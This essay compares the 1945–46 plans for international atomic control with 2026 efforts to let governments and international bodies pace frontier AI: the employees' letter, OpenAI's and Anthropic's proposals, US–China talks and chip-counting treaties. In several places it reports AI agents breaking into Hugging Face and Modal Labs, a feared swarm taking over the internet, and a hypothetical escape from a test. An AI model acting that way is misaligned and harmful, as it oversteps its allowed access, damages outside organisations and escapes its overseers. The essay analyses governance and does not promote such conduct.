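Secrecy also made it hard for them to act together. Many workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they had no reason to sign the petition. The army stopped it from circulating at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and at Los Alamos Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could watch their letter gather 747 names in a day. They could also threaten to leave and take the company's value with them, whereas a walkout in July 1945 would have left the army with the bombs it already had.

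Signing was risky too. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* records that General Groves was already writing to Churchill's science adviser for information he could use against Szilard. After the war, few signers could keep working on weapons, although some no longer wanted to.

### What the scientists won in 1946

After Hiroshima, the scientists could talk about the bomb in public, and newspapers and politicians wanted to hear from them. About thirty went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby, give interviews and explain atomic energy.

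They first campaigned against the May–Johnson bill, which the army supported and which would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy at home. Most ordinary scientists on the project opposed the bill, although Oppenheimer and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant supported it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. News of a Soviet spy ring then turned public opinion towards the military, and for a time Truman refused to support civilian control. But in August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

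Scientists who could not get a petition to the president in July 1945 had helped change the law a year later. They had passed the point of no return for stopping the attack on Hiroshima, but they could still influence atomic policy.

Winning the fight over the domestic atomic energy bill took time the scientists could have spent on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into the domestic law than into studying plans for international control. The fight also led conservatives who supported the army on the domestic bill to side with the army against international control.

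### Three plans for international control

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer led its consultants. He had to teach the others how atomic energy worked, and he wrote much of the report they finished in March.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still have power stations, using fuel from the Authority. The report concluded that inspections would not be enough if countries owned dangerous plants, because inspectors would have to work out what each one was for. Under the Authority's monopoly, any dangerous plant owned by a country would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among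 several countries, so that no country would get them all if the scheme collapsed.

The report relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with a substance meant to make it useless for bombs but still good for power. Other scientists soon criticized the idea as impractical, and it never worked as hoped. The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and changed it. On 14 June he told the commission that its choice was "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days later.

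| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-related plants | UN agency owns or manages them | The same | No UN ownership |
| Mining and refining | UN agency | Private industry, under UN licence or inspection | No UN ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Countries that cheat | Relies mainly on cooperation and openness | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punished under national law, with the veto kept |

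Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything comparable.

The order of the steps matters because agreements can collapse halfway. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of success if the previous one succeeds. If one country reveals its secrets in the first stage and its rival disarms in the last, the chance that the secrets are revealed is 80 per cent, but the chance that the rival disarms is only 33 per cent. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs almost immediately and then had to trust other governments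 to punish their own violators.

Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could use to block punishment for violations. Acheson and Wallace both thought this effort was misplaced, because if a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whether or not that country vetoed a resolution.

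In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was mainly meant to restrain the Soviet Union. It could not go ahead without Soviet support, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### When each window closed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, treats that test as the point after which a central atomic authority was no longer possible, but the chance of an agreement had probably gone long before.

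| Actor | What it might have changed | When its window probably closed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists on the project | The use of the bomb without warning | By June 1945 |
| The United States | Stalin's decision to build his own bomb at full speed | August 1945 |
| Scientists after the war | The plan that America offered | March 1946, when Truman appointed Baruch |
| The Soviet Union | America's willingness to make a deal | Mid-1946 |
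| The UN commission | Who owned uranium and bomb plants | December 1946, if it ever had one |

The date of the American point of no return is the most doubtful. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and even an earlier offer might not have changed his mind. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had also lost hope of an agreement, and both governments kept negotiating largely for propaganda. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had no power to take over a mine or a factory, so it could act only if both governments agreed.

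American officials thought they had much more time. From November 1945 Groves usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and Franck's group had given a similar estimate. Both turned out to be about right. Groves was counting on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, but he told so few people about it that hardly anyone could question his reasoning.

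Secrecy also hid how little leverage the United States had as the only nuclear power. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Some generals, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. But the air force did not know where many of the Soviet plants were, and an attack would probably have started a war that American ground forces were too small to win.

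### Whether agreement was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Suppose three independent obstacles each had a 70 per cent chance of preventing an agreement. The chance of reaching one would have been less than 3 per cent, and removing one obstacle would have raised it only to 9 per cent. A more tactful negotiator than Baruch would therefore have helped very little.

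One obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Another was Stalin. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. If he was right, an agreement was never possible, and American mistakes in 1946 did not prevent one. The Franck Report had argued instead that only a lack of trust stood in the way, since every country would be terrified of nuclear war.

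Some historians also think a different result was possible. Vladislav Zubok speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled the problem differently from Truman if he had lived. However, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was initially more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

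Historians also disagree about Baruch's motives. Many believe he offered as much as he thought was safe for the United States, while others see his plan as propaganda that he expected Stalin to reject. There has been much less historical work on the Soviet side of the negotiations. There is no way to test whether the plan could have succeeded, and the answer depends on how much of the history one imagines changing. Better negotiating would probably not have saved it, but a different Soviet leader might have.

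### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most encouraging lesson for people who want to control AI is that an extreme proposal can become official policy. The United States formally offered to give up its atomic monopoly less than a year after Hiroshima. Support from hard-headed officials such as Baruch helped make this possible, though they abandoned the idea as soon as it became inconvenient. Stimson made his strongest appeal for international control just before he retired, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office.

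They also think technical experts may achieve more by shaping politics than by doing slightly more research. Oppenheimer's expertise let him write most of a plan, but he made a poor impression on Truman and was outside his inner circle when Truman handed that plan to Baruch. Their warning about secrecy applies to the American tests of AI models, since outsiders cannot challenge a classified threshold.

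The comparison with AI is limited because governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. An agreement between states would also have to bind those companies, which can lobby against it. But the US government showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic withdraw a model in an evening. Private development also lets worried researchers change employers or take their case to the public, which Szilard could not do during the war.

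AI also spreads much faster. The United States kept its atomic monopoly for four years, while Epoch AI estimates that open AI models trail the leaders by about four months. Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, about a fifth of the way through the American monopoly. A four-month lead would have ended before then. A rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it, and governments can try to control those. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe think that atomic tests and supply chains were easier to monitor than AI is, and that control is easier when dangerous uses can be separated from useful ones. AI safeguards face a problem like that of denatured fuel, because the same model can repair software or attack it.

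In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more open than atomic research had been. That is less true now that the labs keep their strongest models private.

The bombings of 1945 showed the public that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI has had no comparable demonstration. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing anyone, and most people know AI mainly through products they find useful. Compton had argued that the world would not be properly warned unless the bomb was used, and the attack that Franck's group opposed did help the scientists get a hearing. Even so, governments did not agree on international control. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The LessWrong essay, also published as *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that limited, targeted enforcement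 may be far more feasible than putting a dangerous technology under one powerful monopoly.

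## Attempts in 2026 to pass leverage from labs to states and international bodies

In July 2026, researchers at the leading AI labs asked for something like the international control that atomic scientists had wanted for atomic energy. The army those scientists had worked for tried to keep them quiet, but OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the AI researchers. Over the next few months, both companies called for laws that would bind them, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to discuss the dangers of AI.

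Labs that call for such laws are offering governments some of their leverage, but governments need more than the offer to use it. Suppose the engineer at a dam wants the town council to be able to open the floodgates. The council needs the right to order them opened, a key so that it doesn't have to rely on the engineer, and knowledge of which gates to open and how high the water is. If the gates take six hours to open, the council needs all of this at least six hours before the flood. Even then, opening the gates will save the town only if the flood is small enough.

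A handoff from a lab to a government works under the same conditions. The government must not have passed its own point of no return, it must get knowledge as well as authority, it must have enough lead time, and the lab must not keep a veto. A lab that gives up formal authority can still keep an informal veto if only its staff can interpret the warning signs, because the lab then decides when the government learns of a danger.

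| Step | From | To | What changed hands by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Lab staff | US government | A public warning |
| Call for mandatory rules, September | OpenAI | Congress and California | Political support |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent evaluators | Some access to the labs |
| Incident channel, September | US and Chinese governments | Each other | An agreement to exchange warnings |
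| "Joint guardrails", November | US and Chinese governments | Each other | Nothing published |

None of these steps moved any money or gave a government a new power to stop a lab.

### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". As The Decoder points out, they wanted the means to slow AI development but were not yet asking anyone to use them.

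The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By one estimate, about 10 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Those shares are far below the 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023. The 2026 signatories made no threat, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

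They said competition keeps labs from slowing down on their own. Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would do better if neither did. In a made-up example, two labs earn 8 each if they both slow down and 5 each if they both race. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. Whatever its rival does, a lab earns 2 more by racing.

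A government fine of 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice. But if the government caught only half the labs that raced, the expected fine would be 1.5, and both labs would race again. A limit on AI development therefore needs reliable ways to check on labs, which the signatories said the world doesn't have.

Labs can't simply agree on a limit among themselves either, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed. The labs need the government's help here, because it could give them legal permission to cooperate.

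Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the signatories had played down the danger. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against an AI system that could keep making itself more intelligent. thezvi replied that the vague wording got more people to sign, including more important ones. The wording also lets a government agree with all of it and do very little.

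Another signatory from OpenAI, Jason Wolfe, wanted to start with more openness about training and the models labs use internally. He argued that the public and policymakers can't decide how fast AI should advance without knowing how fast it is advancing. The executives who signed could have given the government much of that information without waiting for an international effort.

A report by IFP, a Washington think tank, turned the request into more specific tasks. It recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them. Countries with national AI institutes would build the technical capacity for this together. It is reasonable to start this work years before anyone needs it, because inspectors need time to learn how to check a training run before they have to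 stop one.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. One addition it wanted would protect companies in Hugging Face's position. If a lab's model got past another organization's security during development and reached protected systems, the lab would have to tell that organization promptly in writing.

OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessments, incident reports, stronger cybersecurity and shared ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. He described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI capabilities outpace the institutions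 that must govern them. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support.

Fortune (2026) cited an expert who suggested that OpenAI might want stricter rules only partly to prevent a catastrophe. People often suspect large companies of favouring rules that small competitors can't afford. If a law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $100 million.

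Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the handful of rich labs with the most capable systems. He also argues that a public law would reduce the concentration of power, because labs currently make most of their own rules. Exempting smaller companies addresses the worry about start-ups, but OpenAI could still help write rules that favor it over Google or Anthropic. Brockman's donation to the campaign for light regulation also makes it harder to predict what the company would do if a strict bill came close to passing.

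Congress was still not close to acting at the end of November. Yassamin Ansari, the congresswoman who wants to ban superintelligence, was asking how many more warnings her colleagues needed before they acted, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. California's new framework for independent assessments is voluntary, so labs can refuse to be assessed. OpenAI says it would prefer Congress to require such assessments nationally, which would remove that option.

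### Amodei's three steps

The same week, Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

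He also said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. He compared studying them for such dangers to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this reasoning, a slowdown becomes more useful as models become more dangerous. That could tempt people to delay it until shortly before the point of no return, when a mistake about the date does the most harm.

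His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check compliance.

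Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR, the evaluator he names, is a nonprofit without that power. If METR learns that a model is dangerous, it may have to rely on the lab, the press or a government to act. The labs still decide how much the evaluators see.

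Requiring labs to report to the government might help, but thezvi expects labs to find ways around the requirement. Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own separate policy. An official who received only the SB 53 framework might learn little about how the company makes decisions.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to who would be in charge. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that the industry slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing for the share sale. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance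 and shut China out of decisions about AI. That charge has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Amodei returned to the question of self-interest in his second essay, on 30 November. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and set a pace for the industry. States could usually pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted the law to protect it would have asked for the opposite on both points. The proposal might still hurt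 Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but it is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation.

Timing is a bigger problem. Amodei's warning about the swarm implies a deadline between March and September 2027. If Congress took a year after his November outline to pass a law, and regulators needed six months to apply it, the law would not start to work until May 2028. He said in September that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time, but those would leave the labs with their veto during the months that worry him most.

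### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, according to Alberto. Less than two weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he agreed to regular talks with China on AI and a direct channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other.

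A channel like this can prevent a disaster caused by a misunderstanding. If an American lab's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under military attack. But the American government can't make that call unless it knows about the escape, and no federal law required labs to report such incidents. The United States may therefore need a reporting law rather than a better telephone line to Beijing.

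Treasury Secretary Bessent still described the direct channel as something to establish when he spoke before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models. Sharing test methods would transfer technical tools, but it would be delicate because a test of how well a model can hack also gives the other side some information about how to build one that hacks better.

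Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to Chinese state media, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. However, VOA did not find the agreement Bessent described in any written statement from the meeting.

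Even a written version would be hard to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, would satisfy a rule that a human must be involved but would have little real leverage over the decisions.

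The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it "may be too super", but he gave no details or dates. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. At the summit in Shenzhen he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

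Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their talks had at least moved the subject from labs, which could only make requests, to two people who could give orders. But neither leader had yet given the other any way to check what happens inside his country's data centres.

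### Plans that depend on counting chips

Some of the most ambitious proposals start with the data centres that train advanced models, because the large numbers of chips involved are hard to hide and so easier to check than promises about research or intentions.

One such attempt is Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present it as "the least bad plan we currently know of", not as a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Buteau, its central claim is that governments need a treaty on computing power because labs' voluntary promises won't be enough.

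The plan must be in place, at the latest, before AI can do the research without its makers. If that happens at the start of 2030, and the two governments need two years to negotiate and one to install the checks (both invented lead times), they have to begin by January 2027. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo became considerably more optimistic after the employees' letter. But neither the letter nor the talks in Shenzhen had started such a negotiation.

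A more drastic version would dismantle the industry that makes the chips. This would slow progress but could also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips might be the largest left if the world had got rid of most of its chips, whereas it would be small in a world full of monitored data centres.

MIRI's draft agreement of 2025, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, and would track chips and check what their owners do with them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues thought that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that later advances could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

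The spread of chips is one of two changes that could close this window. If 200 sites have enough chips to train a dangerous model, and that number doubles every year, inspectors will have to watch 1,600 sites after three years. They will also have to find chips bought before tracking began.

More efficient training would also weaken a treaty's limit on computing. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 units of computing today, and a treaty bans training runs of more than 100. If researchers halve the amount needed every year, a developer can build the model within the limit after about three years and four months. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch ever smaller data centres and forbid more ordinary uses of AI. They could instead ban research into efficiency, which is why MIRI's draft covers research as well as chips. But that ban would be harder to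 enforce, because inspectors can spot data centres from the air but can't observe researchers' ideas.

Alfour has promoted a plan for middle powers to act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Countries that could not stop superintelligence on their own would agree not to build it, then put growing pressure on anyone who carried on. They already have some leverage. For example, the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and American labs want customers in Europe and Asia.

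That leverage lasts only as long as the superpowers need what these countries sell or buy, which puts the middle powers in much the same position as the workers in *Gradual Disempowerment*. KJZZ reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, fewer chips will go abroad, which would make a treaty between two superpowers easier to verify but leave the middle powers with fewer data centres to bargain with.

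Their plan also has a longer lead time. If the coalition took two years to form and another year to bring the superpowers into negotiations, and the superpowers then needed the same three years as in Plan A, it would have had to start by January 2024 to meet a January 2030 deadline. It could save time by talking to the superpowers while it was still forming. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks that only the United States and China would be needed at the start.

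The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size, and that the United Nations should start work on verifying advanced AI before the next major leap in capability. A body with broad support would eventually be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. The institute wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central part in setting standards. Including more of those countries would probably slow the negotiations.

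### The case against handing power upward

An authority that can inspect and shut down every large data centre has great power over everyone who uses AI. A government with that power could keep the best models for its own police and army while denying them to opponents. Lehane is right that labs already hold power nobody elected them to have, but customers can leave one lab for another. Under a worldwide treaty, they would have no alternative. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report tried to limit a similar danger by spreading the Authority's plants among several countries.

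Governments are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. The hobbits need his help against an army already cutting down his forest.

A slow government loses leverage when labs may release a model unless officials object, but if labs have to wait for approval, its slowness delays the release instead. The Decoder reports that Amodei's June essay used aviation as its example, since an aircraft has to pass inspection before anyone can sell it. But if approval is required, a bad or timid agency could hold up useful models for years. One of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter said he would fight any system of endless, unachievable tests.

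A state might also race harder than a lab. It can spend more, work in secret and order others to help, and it may believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will win every future war. Suppose a lab values winning at 100 and losing control of its AI at −900. Racing is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing control is below 10 per cent. A state that values winning at 300 and losing control at the same −900 would race at any risk below 25 per cent.

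But a state should also count harm to its citizens that a company might ignore. If it put the harm from losing control at 2,700, it would stop at the same 10 per cent as the lab. Whether a handoff makes a race worse therefore depends partly on what leaders think they could lose. Xi's remarks about human control and Trump's about AI being "too super" are slight evidence that both see some danger, but their disputes over chips and Trump's belief that the winner takes everything are evidence that they also think they could gain from winning.

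These objections apply much more to a government that takes over AI development than to one that can only block it. A lab can keep its own power to stop when a government gains one. If a lab and a regulator each independently chose to stop 60 per cent of dangerous training runs, 84 per cent would be stopped if either could act alone. Only 36 per cent would be stopped if both had to agree.
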